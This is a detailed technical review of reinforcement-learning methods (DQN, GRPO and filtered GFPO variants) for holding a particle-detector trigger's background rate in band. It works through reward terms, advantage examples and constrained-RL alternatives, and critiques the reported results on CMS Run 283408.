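Once the new threshold has run for a batch, the reward combines three terms:

R = λ₁ × (rate term) + (1 − λ₁) × (signal term) − λ₂ × (move term).

The weight λ₁ sets the importance of a stable rate relative to signal, and λ₂ sets the cost of moving the threshold. If d is the distance between the background rate and its target, and δ is half the width of the tolerance band, then

- rate term = 1 − (d/δ)² inside the band, and 1 − d/δ outside it;
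- signal term = α × (efficiency for top-quark pairs) + (1 − α) × (efficiency for h → 4b);
- move term = (size of the threshold change) / Δc_max.

With a target of 100 kHz and an illustrative band of 10 kHz on either side, a rate of 104 kHz gives d/δ = 0.4 and a rate term of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. A rate of 120 kHz gives d/δ = 2 and a rate term of 1 − 2 = −1. The rate term is 1 on target and 0 at either edge of the band.

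Small errors reduce the reward only slightly, so 102 kHz still scores 0.96. The reward falls fastest just inside the edge of the band, dropping by 0.19 from 109 to 110 kHz but by only 0.10 from 110 to 111 kHz. The straight line outside the band probably helps to keep training stable. If the quadratic continued, a batch at 200 kHz would score −99 instead of −9, and a few extreme batches could dominate what the agent learns. But the straight line also means that the reward contains no special penalty for crossing the limit.

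As a result, the highest reward may not coincide with the highest in-band fraction, which is the share of time steps with the rate inside the band. For example, three batches at 109 kHz are all inside the band, and their rate terms total 0.57. The rate terms for two batches at 100 kHz and one at 112 kHz total 1.8, although the 112 kHz batch is outside the band.

The rate term also gives 88 and 112 kHz the same score, −0.2, although in a real Level-1 trigger the lower rate leaves capacity unused and the higher one risks dead time.

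Chance also affects the score. With 20,000-event batches and the illustrative band, random scatter in the measured rate would lower the average rate term for a perfect threshold from 1 to roughly zero.

The move term discourages the agent from reacting to this scatter. The PD formula does react to it, which is a weakness. Suppose λ₁ is 0.5, λ₂ is 0.05, the cap is 5 GeV and each GeV shifts the rate by 2 kHz. Correcting an error of 4 kHz takes a 2 GeV move, which adds a penalty of 0.02 and improves the weighted rate term by 0.08. For an error of 1 kHz, the penalty and the improvement are both 0.005, so the correction has no net benefit on the next batch alone. If λ₂ were ten times larger, the two would be equal at an error of 10 kHz, the full distance to the edge of the band.

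The published notation is ambiguous because the subscript refers to the previous threshold change, while *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* interprets the term as a penalty on each step's own change. The difference matters for methods that compare several actions from the same state, because a penalty on the previous change would be the same for every action and would cancel out of the comparison.

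### When signal outweighs stability

The balance between rate and signal depends on how much a higher rate increases efficiency. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the signal term is the average of the two signal efficiencies. The H_T trigger's initial efficiencies on real data are 86.0 and 11.3 percent, so the term starts at about 0.49. The table assumes that every extra 10 kHz of background adds one percentage point to this average. For h → 4b, that is close to what the trigger would gain if signal and background grew in proportion. The table leaves out chance and the move term.

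| Weight on the rate, λ₁ | Reward at 104 kHz | Reward at 120 kHz | Rate with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.805 | −0.849 | 100 kHz |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | −0.247 | 100.05 kHz |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.356 | 100.5 kHz |
| 0.01 | 0.494 | 0.491 | 105 kHz |
| 0.005 | 0.492 | 0.499 | above the band |

Under these assumptions, the agent trades a stable rate for more signal only when the rate term has almost no weight. The signal term is large, but most of it doesn't depend on the threshold and so can't affect the agent's decision. Leaving the band increases the reward only if each extra 10 kHz raises the weighted efficiency by more than λ₁/(1 − λ₁). For λ₁ = 0.5, the gain would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. It would have to exceed 11 points for λ₁ = 0.1 and 1 point for λ₁ = 0.01.

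With any ordinary weighting, then, the signal term does little more than pull the rate slightly above its target.

The reward resembles a cost function that Emami and colleagues had already defined for running both triggers together:

cost = |rate − target| / (4 kHz) + (1 − efficiency) / 0.05.

Here an error of 4 kHz adds the same penalty as losing five percentage points of efficiency. The 2025 talk by Chen and colleagues gives weights of 100 and 0.2, which express the same exchange rate if both quantities are in percent. In the newer reward, with the illustrative band, λ₁ would have to be about 0.24 for the two penalties to be equal. The older cost function rises linearly from the target, so it penalizes small errors more heavily than the newer reward does. If efficiency changes by one percentage point per 10 kHz, the older cost function has its minimum exactly at the target.

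### A stand-in for discovery

Physicists want a trigger that helps them make discoveries and precise measurements, but nobody can calculate that benefit while the detector is running, so the rate and the two efficiencies serve as stand-ins. Using them means assuming that the simulation describes the signals correctly and that a threshold suited to top-quark pairs and h → 4b will also suit other processes.

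The second assumption is fairly harmless for a single threshold. Lowering the cut can only let in more events of any kind, so adding more processes to the reward would change the size of the incentive to loosen the threshold but never turn it into an incentive to tighten it. The value of α matters little for the same reason.

The choice of processes matters much more when several triggers share one rate budget. Extra rate for the H_T trigger then leaves less for the anomaly-detection trigger, and the reward determines which events fill the budget. A reward based on two known signals would give no credit for an unfamiliar event that only the anomaly trigger catches. In one test, Emami and colleagues therefore reserved half of the 100 kHz for events that only the anomaly trigger accepts, while aiming to keep 90 percent of top-quark pairs.

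*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes two other possible objectives. One rewards events that look unlikely under a model of known background, which avoids choosing particular signals but may also reward detector faults. The other treats trigger experts' past threshold and prescale changes as demonstrations and infers the experts' goals from them. An agent trained this way would inherit the experts' habits, including any excess caution about loosening a cut.

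Someone must also choose the weights. In existing trigger controllers, they are set by grid search, the method the team used for the PD gains. Reinforcement learning removes those gains but adds λ₁, λ₂ and α, and testing a new set of weights requires training a new agent instead of rerunning a formula.

Pursuing a defined objective does not necessarily require a learning agent. Emami and colleagues point out that their cost can be minimized without a neural network, and they tested a simple search that sets both triggers' thresholds together. After each batch, the controller tries a 10-by-10 grid of threshold pairs near the current setting and finds the pair with the lowest cost. It then averages the best pairs from the last five batches to set the next thresholds. Its efficiencies came very close to those of an "ideal" controller that knows the next batch in advance.

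For a single threshold, such a search would need only a handful of trials per batch, so it is a strong baseline for a learned agent. Learning is easier to justify for large menus, because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of thresholds. A trained policy might also anticipate changes, while a search over past batches can only react after they occur. *Learning to Trigger* applies reinforcement learning to the single-threshold problem, where these advantages are smallest.

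### The deep Q-network and earlier attempts

The group had been planning to use reinforcement learning since at least 2024. *Autonomous discoveries using a modular ecosystem for adaptive anomaly detection* (Gandrakota, Tosciri and colleagues, 2024), a conference poster that Emami presented, announced a benchmark "based on reinforcement learning" for anomaly triggers on public CMS data. In June 2025, Ding presented tests of deep Q-learning on both triggers, each repeated 20 times. The abstract of Ding's talk describes an agent that balances bandwidth, computing limits and sensitivity to new physics, but the slides cover a narrower task, holding one trigger's background acceptance at a target.

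That target was 5 percent, at which the measured rate is much less noisy than at the realistic 0.25 percent. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues still listed a reinforcement learning agent among their next steps, and Emami and colleagues left such an agent to future work in their January 2026 paper. *Learning to Trigger* uses a deep Q-network (DQN) as a baseline for the newer methods.

A DQN is a neural network that estimates a value, Q, for every action the agent could take in a given state. Q is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Once trained, the agent picks the action with the highest Q. This works well when the agent chooses from a short list of threshold steps. Ding's 2025 slides instead describe the action as a continuous adjustment, which a standard DQN cannot handle because it would have to find the best of infinitely many actions.

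The network learns by comparing its estimates with what happens next. Suppose the rate is 88 kHz, and the agent lowers the threshold by 4 GeV and earns a reward of 0.7. The network estimates that the best action from the new state is worth 6.5. With γ = 0.9, the training target for the original action is

0.7 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.55.

If the network had valued that action at 6.0, training shifts its estimate towards 6.55. Over many repetitions, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect later rewards.

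Three additions make this work in practice. The agent takes random actions, often at first and rarely later, so that it tries options it currently rates poorly. It stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive batches are too similar to learn from in order. A second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the 6.5 in the example, so that the target does not shift with every adjustment.

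Threshold control is awkward for this method because the actions differ little in value. In the illustrative case of 20,000-event batches and a band of ±10 kHz, a threshold that is off by 4 kHz lowers the average rate term by only about 0.05, while chance makes that term vary by about 0.9 from batch to batch. The network would need at least hundreds of comparable batches to detect such a difference. Looking further ahead adds noise but little information, because each decision only slightly affects later ones. The paper's other two learning methods, GRPO and GFPO, compare several candidate changes from the same moment instead of using a network to estimate values.

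## Training on thresholds that keep the rate in bounds

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores a group of sampled threshold changes and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The method comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project on mathematical reasoning in language models. According to *OR Else* (2026), DeepSeek later used it at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. When applied to the trigger, GRPO can reinforce thresholds that leave the rate out of bounds, so Ding and colleagues adapted GFPO to prevent this.

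### Scoring several thresholds on the same events

Before each batch, the policy gives every allowed step a probability. The trainer draws a group of steps from these probabilities and works out the background rate and the reward R that each would produce. The advantage of candidate i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and steps with a negative advantage less likely. This example uses an illustrative band of 90 to 110 kHz and only the rate term of the reward. Candidate steps with rates of 98, 104, 112 and 120 kHz have rate terms of 0.96, 0.84, −0.2 and −1.0. Subtracting the mean of 0.15 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.80 gives advantages of +1.01, +0.86, −0.44 and −1.43, so the two in-band steps become more likely and the other two less likely.

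GRPO also limits how far one group of samples can move the policy. It stops giving credit for changing a step's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a set limit. If the limit is a 20 percent increase, raising a step's probability from 25 percent to beyond 30 percent brings no further credit. Shrivastava and colleagues use a version that also penalizes moving away from a reference policy and adds a small bonus for randomness, so that the policy keeps exploring different options.

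To compare candidates, the trainer must compute the rate each threshold would have produced, including thresholds the trigger never used, which is easy with stored events. The team's data files on Hugging Face contain each event's precomputed H_T, anomaly score and vertex count. Counting how many scores in a batch exceed a cut gives its rate, and the same count on the matched simulated signal events gives the signal efficiency. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes the filter as acting on each candidate's "implied rate", which fits this procedure. Emami and colleagues had already re-cut events this way for their "ideal" controller, which tried a 100-by-100 grid of threshold pairs on every batch.

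The threshold does not affect the collisions, so applying a different threshold to the same collisions shows exactly which ones it would have kept. By contrast, a robot that has taken a step can return to the same position and try another only in a simulator.

Measuring the whole group on one batch also removes much of the noise that makes threshold control hard for a DQN. If the true rates at two thresholds differ by 4 kHz, measuring them on separate batches of 20,000 events would make the measured difference scatter by about 20 kHz. On the same batch, the difference depends only on the events whose scores lie between the two thresholds. There are two such events on average, so the difference scatters by about 3 kHz. But the candidates still share the batch's overall scatter, which can push all their measured rates out of band.

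### When every candidate is out of band

According to Chen, none of the sampled candidates kept the rate within its tolerance band on about 30 percent of steps. GRPO still reinforces the least bad candidates on those steps. One example is a group with rates of 113, 118, 125 and 140 kHz, again counting only the rate term.

| Rate (kHz) | Rate term | Difference from the mean of −1.4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
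| 113 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +1.08 |
| 118 | −0.8 | +0.6 | +0.59 |
| 125 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 140 | −3.0 | −1.6 | −1.57 |

GRPO makes the steps to 113 and 118 kHz more likely, although both leave the rate out of band. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a sample's advantage depends only on its value relative to its peers. Adding the same amount to every reward would not change the advantage, so GRPO treats a group of poor candidates the same as a group of good ones whose rewards have the same spacing.

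Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the problem. If the four rates were 136, 138, 140 and 142 kHz, each would differ from the next by one accepted event in a batch of 20,000. The rewards would be nearly equal, but the advantages would be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These nearly identical failures would therefore influence the policy about as strongly as a group with one clearly better result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this tendency to magnify small differences as a bias of GRPO and mentions a proposal to drop the division.

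In the group above, GRPO favours the steps that come closest to the band, so it moves the policy in the right direction. A single update therefore doesn't support Chen's description of the result as a structural failure that pushes the policy further out of band. If a sudden jump in background raised the rate to 160 kHz, and the largest allowed step could lower it by only 10 kHz, the agent should learn to take that step because 150 kHz would be the best available result.

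The harm is clearer when a better step exists but was not sampled. If another allowed step would have given 104 kHz, the update does not reinforce it and instead reinforces the 118 kHz step, whose correction is too small. GRPO should eventually correct this, because the better step will score well whenever the policy samples it, but this may take a long time if the policy rarely samples it. Meanwhile, each step sets the starting threshold for the next batch, so an agent that corrects too little also starts that batch outside the band, and its next group is again likely to contain no feasible candidate. This may be what Chen means.

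How much a larger group helps depends on why the candidates missed the band. Sampling more candidates is effective if a feasible step exists but the policy picks it too rarely. Suppose each sampled step has a 14 percent chance of being feasible. A group of 8 then has a 30 percent chance of containing no feasible candidate, because 0.86⁸ ≈ 0.30. That chance falls to 9 percent for a group of 16 and to below 3 percent for a group of 24.

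*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in language models. Small groups often miss rare correct answers but still contain both right and wrong ones, so the update concentrates probability on answers that are already common. Available compute limits group sizes in language models because every extra candidate is a whole new response. For trigger thresholds, an extra candidate requires only another count of stored scores. With a short list of allowed steps, the trainer could check every step instead of relying on sampling to find a feasible one.

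In other cases, no allowed step can reach the band. With the illustrative cap on threshold changes, a single step shifts the rate by at most 10 kHz, so it can bring a batch into the band only if the current threshold would have given between 80 and 120 kHz. Even with a perfectly centred threshold, the rate falls outside that range by chance in about one in seven batches of 20,000 events. No group size would help with these batches, and the agent can learn little from them because it could not have predicted the deviation. Batches with unusually high and low rates are about equally common, so their effects on the policy should roughly cancel, but they make training noisier.

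The 30 percent figure therefore depends on the width of the band, the batch size and the step limit as well as on the learning method. Chen did not separate the steps where sampling missed a feasible threshold from those where none was within reach, and a larger group can fix only the first kind.

### The original method for language models

Shrivastava and colleagues developed GFPO because reinforcement learning had made language models better at mathematics but also much wordier. During 100 steps of GRPO training, the average response of Microsoft's model Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens, or word fragments. Harder questions alone did not explain the extra length. The model answered some questions from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. For 72 percent of those questions, longer responses were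 more likely to be wrong.

GFPO changes how GRPO assigns credit. The trainer samples a larger group of G responses, ranks them by a chosen measure such as length, and keeps the best k. It then calculates advantages using only the rewards of the kept responses:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the kept rewards) / (standard deviation of the kept rewards).

Responses that the filter removes get an advantage of zero, so the reward only distinguishes between those that remain. For example, if the filter keeps the eight shortest of 16 responses, training favours the correct ones among those eight.

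The team started from Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They trained it for 100 steps, using about 6,400 mathematics problems in all. GRPO sampled 8 responses per problem, and GFPO sampled 8, 16 or 24 and never kept more than 8. The tests covered two years of AIME questions, a broader set of olympiad-level mathematics called Omni-MATH, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The main measure was excess length reduction, the share of the length GRPO had added that GFPO removed:

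(GRPO length − GFPO length) / (GRPO length − length before reinforcement learning).

The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

| Training method | Responses kept / sampled | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Excess length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.2% | 9,500 | – |
| GRPO | 8 / 8 | 72.1% | 13,000 | 0% |
| GFPO, shortest | 6 / 8 | 72.7% | 12,900 | 4.8% |
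| GFPO, shortest | 8 / 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 29.7% |
| GFPO, shortest | 4 / 16 | 72.0% | 11,500 | 44.2% |
| GFPO, shortest | 8 / 24 | 71.7% | 11,100 | 54.1% |
| GFPO, shortest | 4 / 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58.2% |
| GFPO, reward per token | 8 / 16 | 71.7% | 10,200 | 79.5% |

Keeping 6 of 8 responses, with no extra samples, removed less than 5 percent of the excess, while sampling 16 and keeping 6 removed 36 percent. The reduction depended mostly on the fraction kept. Keeping 4 of 16 and 6 of 24, both a quarter of the group, removed 44 and 47 percent. The team found that keeping 25 to 33 percent worked best and that keeping less added little benefit.

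Ranking by reward per token was the most effective filter, reducing excess length by between 71 percent on the 2025 AIME and 85 percent on the 2024 AIME. This ranking can keep a few long wrong answers, which the comparison then explicitly discourages. A filter that keeps only the shortest responses gives the model no direct signal about responses longer than those it keeps. However, ranking by reward per token made the training curve more erratic.

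Another version kept between 4 and 8 of 16 responses, with more kept for hard questions than for easy ones. It removed 46 percent of the excess length with an average accuracy of 72.9 percent. Although the training included no programming problems, GRPO had lengthened responses on LiveCodeBench from 10,300 to 13,900 tokens without improving accuracy. Keeping the 4 shortest of 24 responses removed 57 percent of that growth.

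Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GRPO and any version of GFPO. On the 2025 AIME, however, GRPO scored 72.4 percent and all nine GFPO versions scored lower, between 68.5 and 70.8 percent. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same GRPO model, but GFPO could still be slightly less accurate on the hardest mathematics.

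The compute needed for training is a more serious limitation for language models than for the trigger. Tripling the group from 8 to 24 requires generating three times as many responses, each thousands of tokens long. The team accepts this because a company trains a model once and then saves compute on every response. In threshold control, the extra samples take almost no compute, but there is no comparable saving later because the trained agent makes one small decision per batch either way.

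### Two filters for the trigger

*Learning to Trigger* replaces the ranking by length with two filters of its own, GFPO-F and GFPO-FR. GFPO-F works as follows:

1. Sample a group of threshold changes from the policy.
2. Calculate the background rate that each would give.
3. Rank the candidates by the distance between that rate and the target, whether or not they are in band.
4. Keep the k closest.
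5. Calculate advantages from the kept candidates' rewards and give the rest zero.

GFPO-FR puts feasible candidates first and ranks them by signal:

1. Sample a group of threshold changes and calculate the background rate and signal efficiency of each.
2. Separate the feasible candidates from those that are out of band.
3. Rank the feasible ones by signal efficiency and keep up to k of them.
4. If there are fewer than k, fill the remaining places with the out-of-band candidates closest to the band.
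5. Calculate advantages from the kept candidates' rewards and give the rest zero.

Suppose the trainer samples eight candidates and keeps four. The table below weights the rate and the signal term equally and omits the penalty for moving the threshold. As in the earlier example, the signal term is 0.49 at 100 kHz and rises by 0.01 for every extra 10 kHz. The last three columns show the advantages.

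| Rate (kHz) | In band? | Reward | GRPO | GFPO-F | GFPO-FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | No | 0.038 | −0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 94 | Yes | 0.562 | +0.63 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 96 | Yes | 0.663 | +0.89 | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| 102 | Yes | 0.726 | +1.06 | +1.40 | +1.16 |
| 106 | Yes | 0.568 | +0.64 | −0.90 | −0.25 |
| 108 | Yes | 0.429 | +0.28 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 114 | No | 0.052 | −0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 124 | No | −0.443 | −2.03 | 0 | 0 |

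GRPO works well on this group, reinforcing all five feasible steps and discouraging the other three, most strongly the one that leads to 124 kHz.

The filters distinguish more finely among the good candidates. GFPO-F compares only the four closest to the target and concentrates the reinforcement on the step to 102 kHz. It discourages the steps to 94 and 106 kHz, which are in band but have below-average rewards within the kept group. The 124 kHz step is by far the worst, but it receives no penalty because it is not among the four.

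Shrivastava and colleagues noted the same weakness in keeping only the shortest responses. The advantages in the kept group add up to zero, so an update mainly shifts probability from one kept step to another. A discarded step becomes rarer only gradually, as the favoured steps take a larger share of the total probability. This matters little for a policy that already stays close to the band, but GRPO's direct penalties could be more useful early in training, when bad steps are common.

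GFPO-FR keeps the 108 kHz candidate because it has the highest signal efficiency of the five feasible candidates. The reward then ranks it last of the four kept, because 108 kHz is near the edge of the band, and discourages it most strongly. Under these weights, the rule meant to favour signal pushes the policy away from the feasible threshold with the most signal. Ranking by signal efficiency only determines which candidates are compared. For it to help, the reward would have to give signal much more weight, or the advantage in GFPO-FR would have to depend directly on signal efficiency.

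The two filters keep different candidates only when more than k candidates in the group are feasible, which happens when the policy is already doing well. The band is symmetric around the target, so any feasible rate is closer to the target than any out-of-band rate. When k or fewer candidates are feasible, both filters therefore keep all of them and fill the remaining places with the out-of-band candidates closest to the target.

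In the language-model version, the filter selects for length, which the reward covers only weakly because it mainly scores correctness. In the trigger version, GFPO-F ranks candidates by rate error, which is already the main part of the reward, so its filter adds little new information. It mostly removes poor candidates that would otherwise lower the average reward and increase the standard deviation. A GRPO run with the same larger group would show how much of the benefit comes from the filter and how much from the extra samples. The original language-model experiments do not separate these two effects either, because GRPO sampled only eight responses.

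### A larger group with nothing feasible

Now suppose that all eight candidates are out of band. The next table again uses only the rate term and adds four candidates to the earlier group of 113, 118, 125 and 140 kHz.

| Rate (kHz) | Rate term | GRPO advantage | Advantage under GFPO-F or GFPO-FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | −0.3 | +1.14 | +1.37 |
| 116 | −0.6 | +0.89 | +0.34 |
| 118 | −0.8 | +0.72 | −0.34 |
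| 121 | −1.1 | +0.47 | −1.37 |
| 125 | −1.5 | +0.14 | 0 |
| 130 | −2.0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 140 | −3.0 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 150 | −4.0 | −1.95 | 0 |

GFPO-F keeps the four candidates with the smallest rate errors. GFPO-FR has no feasible candidates to keep, so it fills all four places with those closest to the band, which are the same four. All four are still out of band, and both methods reinforce the steps to 113 and 116 kHz. Chen's objection to GRPO, that it rewards the least bad option even when that option violates the constraint, therefore also applies to GFPO in this case.

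The filter does make training more selective. GRPO reinforces five of the eight steps, including the one to 125 kHz, because the very bad results at 140 and 150 kHz lower the average. The filter removes those two from the comparison and reinforces only the two best steps. It discourages the steps to 118 and 121 kHz, which GRPO would reinforce. When the threshold is far from where it should be, this teaches the agent to make larger corrections.

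When none of the sampled candidates is feasible, the filter cannot make one feasible, and it cannot give credit to a feasible step that the policy did not sample. GFPO is then GRPO with a stricter standard for what counts as good. GFPO mainly guards against this by using a larger group, which makes it less common for every candidate to be infeasible.

A trainer could avoid reinforcing out-of-band steps by skipping the update whenever a group contains no in-band candidates. A pass-or-fail reward, with 1 for in-band candidates and 0 for all others, would have the same effect, because every candidate in such a group would score 0 and all the advantages would be zero. *OR Else* mentions the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero in this case.

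However, skipping groups with no feasible candidate would remove the agent's only examples of how to return from far outside the band, where no single step is enough. The agent might then get no training in recovering from a sudden overload. For threshold control, it is probably better to keep the candidates closest to the band.

### Penalties, masks and shields

Reinforcement learning has several older methods for enforcing a limit. Chen told Castel that classical constrained methods do not fix GRPO's failure, because they change the objective or the parameter update but not the set of actions the policy learns from. This is true of the most common approach, but not of all constrained methods.

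The most common approach is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalized reward = R − μ × (size of the violation).

The multiplier μ rises while the agent breaks the limit too often and falls when the agent stays within it. Emami and colleagues' cost functions for several triggers work similarly but have fixed weights. The researchers chose penalties over strict constraints because it may be impossible to satisfy every requirement at once.

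A penalty cannot help GRPO with the original group of 113, 118, 125 and 140 kHz. Those rates are 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 3.0 half-widths beyond the edge of the band. The rate term outside the band is minus this distance, so a penalty with μ = 9 multiplies the rewards by ten, to −3, −8, −15 and −30. The mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so the advantages are still +1.08, +0.59, −0.10 and −1.57. A fixed penalty for any violation also leaves the advantages unchanged, because every candidate receives it and subtracting the mean removes it. With the signal term included, a very large penalty would change the advantages slightly, but GRPO would still reinforce the same two steps.

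Chen's claim holds for a penalty combined with GRPO. In a mixed group, the penalty does have an effect because it widens the gap between feasible and infeasible candidates.

But many constrained methods do not use a group average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives, compares each action with a value network's estimate of what the policy normally earns in that state. If the policy usually earns −0.2 in a given state and samples four steps worth −0.3, −0.8, −1.5 and −3.0, PPO discourages all four, whereas GRPO would reinforce the first two because they are above the group average of −1.4. PPO loses this benefit if the policy regularly does this badly, because its estimate then falls to about −1.4 and the same two steps score above it. The estimate must also be accurate, which is difficult with rewards as noisy as these. Still, this part of the failure comes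 from how GRPO sets its baseline, not from constrained reinforcement learning in general.

Action masking removes forbidden options before the policy chooses, so the agent neither takes them nor learns from them. A trainer with stored scores could mask every threshold change that would put the next batch out of band, and GRPO would then compare only feasible steps. But on a live trigger, nobody knows the next batch's rate in advance, so the mask would have to rely on an estimate from earlier batches. Masking would also need a fallback rule for cases where no options remain, such as choosing the step closest to the band, which is how GFPO-FR fills its empty places.

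In many applications, the mask and the policy have to suit each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026), which deals with recommendation systems, shows that changing how many actions remain available can change the best policy and the situations the agent then encounters. This matters less for a single trigger threshold, because the same collisions arrive whatever the agent does.

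In shielding, a separate rule replaces the agent's proposed action if it is unsafe. This may change what the agent learns, depending on whether training uses the proposed action or the replacement. The cap on threshold changes is a simple shield, though it does not depend on the resulting rate.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes FOCAL, a method that samples and filters much as GFPO does, but filters when the trained agent acts. FOCAL generates several candidate actions, keeps those that a learned estimate classifies as feasible, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. Sampling more candidates can make an agent safer, though it sometimes makes the agent worse at its main task. With a simulated one-legged robot, going from 1 to 16 candidates raised the normalized return from 0.50 to 0.83 and reduced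 the normalized safety cost from 0.40 to zero. With a two-legged robot, more candidates reduced the cost from 0.50 to 0.31, but the return also fell, from 0.75 to 0.69. All versions stayed within the permitted cost.

The table compares how these methods would apply to the trigger.

| Method | Does it change the actions learned from? | With no feasible candidate | Does it check actions in live use? |
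|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | No | Reinforces the least bad | No |
| Action masking | Yes, before the policy chooses | Needs a fallback | Yes, using an estimated rate |
| Shielding | Sometimes | Needs a fallback | Yes, using an estimated rate |
| GFPO-F and GFPO-FR | Yes, after sampling | Reinforces the nearest misses | No |

Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments offer some support for filtering over penalties. Their reward already penalized long correct answers, yet training with GRPO made responses much longer. With the same reward, the stronger versions of filtering removed more than half of the added length. All the runs used the same length penalty, so they do not show whether a stronger penalty would have worked as well as filtering.

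The main difference between GFPO and a mask or shield is that GFPO filters only during training. The filter can use the rate each candidate would produce on the next batch because the trainer already has those events. The trained agent doesn't have the next batch, and nothing checks whether the threshold change it picks will keep the rate in band. *Learning to Trigger* uses the word "enforce" for what the filters do during training, but in operation the agent has only a learned tendency to choose feasible steps. How well it holds the rate on Run 283408 therefore depends on how well that tendency, learned on simulated events, carries over.

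## Judging the reported results

Ding and colleagues trained their agents on simulated collisions and ran them on CMS Run 283408 without further training. With GFPO-F, the H_T trigger's rate was within the tolerance band on 99 percent of time steps, compared with 43 percent under a PID controller. The gap is surprisingly large, because a similar feedback formula had seemed to handle the same run well. It is hard to explain by counting noise unless the two controllers were tested under different conditions.

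### Time inside the band

The table gives the in-band fractions on the real run.

| Trigger | PID | GFPO-F | GFPO-FR | GFPO-F minus PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_T | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Anomaly detection (AD) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The abstract of *Learning to Trigger* reports improvements of 56 and 28 percent. These figures match the last column, so they are percentage points. The relative gains are 130 percent for H_T and 68 percent for AD. If 56 and 28 percent were relative gains, GFPO-F's in-band fractions would be only 0.67 for H_T and 0.52 for AD. The run lasted almost 16.5 hours, so GFPO-F kept the H_T rate in band for about 16.3 hours and PID for about 7.1. GFPO-F kept the AD rate in band for 11.4 hours and PID for 6.8.

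GFPO-F achieved both advertised gains. The other filter, GFPO-FR, gained 52 percentage points on H_T and 20 on AD. The abstract uses the same wording for the gains of 48 and 28 percent on the simulated streams, so these are probably percentage points too.

If the team kept the 20,000-event batches of the earlier study, each fraction comes from 99 batches. If those batches are independent, the 28-point gain over PID on the AD trigger is about four times its standard error, and the H_T gain is about eleven times. Random variation in the number of good batches therefore cannot explain the advantage over PID. The two filters differ by only 4 points on H_T and 8 on AD, or between one and two standard errors, so random variation could explain that difference.

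The in-band fraction does not measure how far a batch falls outside the band. If the band ends at 110 kHz, a batch at 111 kHz counts the same as one at 200 kHz, although only the second would seriously threaten the readout.

### Signal efficiency

For real data, the posted abstract also reports a "further signal-efficiency gain on both triggers", but the detailed results are mixed. On the H_T trigger, the share of top-quark pairs kept over the whole run rose by 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points, while the share of h → 4b decays kept during in-band steps fell by about 2 points. GFPO-F had a similar loss on the AD trigger.

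These changes differ greatly in relative size. The H_T trigger kept 86 percent of top-quark pairs at the start of the run, so 0.35 points is a gain of about 0.4 percent. It kept only 11.3 percent of h → 4b decays, so a loss of 2 points is roughly one in six of the decays it would have recorded.

The agent could not have raised one signal's efficiency by lowering the other's, because a single threshold moves both in the same direction. The two results differ because the top-quark figure averages over the whole run, while the h → 4b figure averages over only the steps when each controller was in band. GFPO-F was in band for nearly every step, and PID for fewer than half.

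Comparing average signal efficiency over in-band batches can mislead even if two controllers use identical thresholds. Emami and colleagues found that signal efficiency improves during the run when a controller keeps the rate steady. Suppose the h → 4b efficiency is 11 percent in the first half and 17 percent in the second. A controller that is always in band averages 14 percent. If another controller has five of every six in-band batches in the second half, its in-band average is 16 percent. The first controller then appears 2 points worse, although it lost no signal.

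Such an effect probably explains part of the reported loss. If signal and background grow in proportion, losing 2 points of h → 4b efficiency requires a rate almost 18 kHz lower. Two controllers within the 90 to 110 kHz band could differ by that much only if one stayed near the top and the other near the bottom. The abstract's reported gain of up to 2 percent in simulation also covers only in-band intervals, so it has the same weakness. A fairer test would compare both controllers on the same batches at the same average background rate.

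The claim of a gain on both triggers may refer to overall efficiency. Wizwand, a website that automatically extracts benchmark results from papers, lists combined efficiencies on Run 283408. The agent in *Learning to Trigger* scores 65.6 percent on H_T and 58.0 percent on AD, against 65.4 and 57.3 percent for the method of Emami and colleagues. Automatic extraction can misread tables, so these figures are tentative. If they are right, the agent improves on both triggers, but by very little.

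The small change in top-quark efficiency also suggests that PID's failures to stay in band did little harm. PID was out of band for more than half the run and still kept almost as many top-quark pairs as GFPO. If its rate had spent hours far below the target, PID should have lost more of these pairs. More likely, the rate scattered on both sides of the target, as it would by chance.

### Two abstracts with different figures

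The ICML conference programme and the version posted online on 22 June 2026 report different results for the same title and team.

| Result | ICML programme | Posted version |
|---|---|---|
| In-band gain, simulated H_T | 38% | 48% |
| In-band gain, simulated AD | 30% | 28% |
| Signal gain in simulation, in-band intervals | up to 5% | up to 2% |
| In-band gain, real H_T | 40% | 56% |
| In-band gain, real AD | 25% | 28% |
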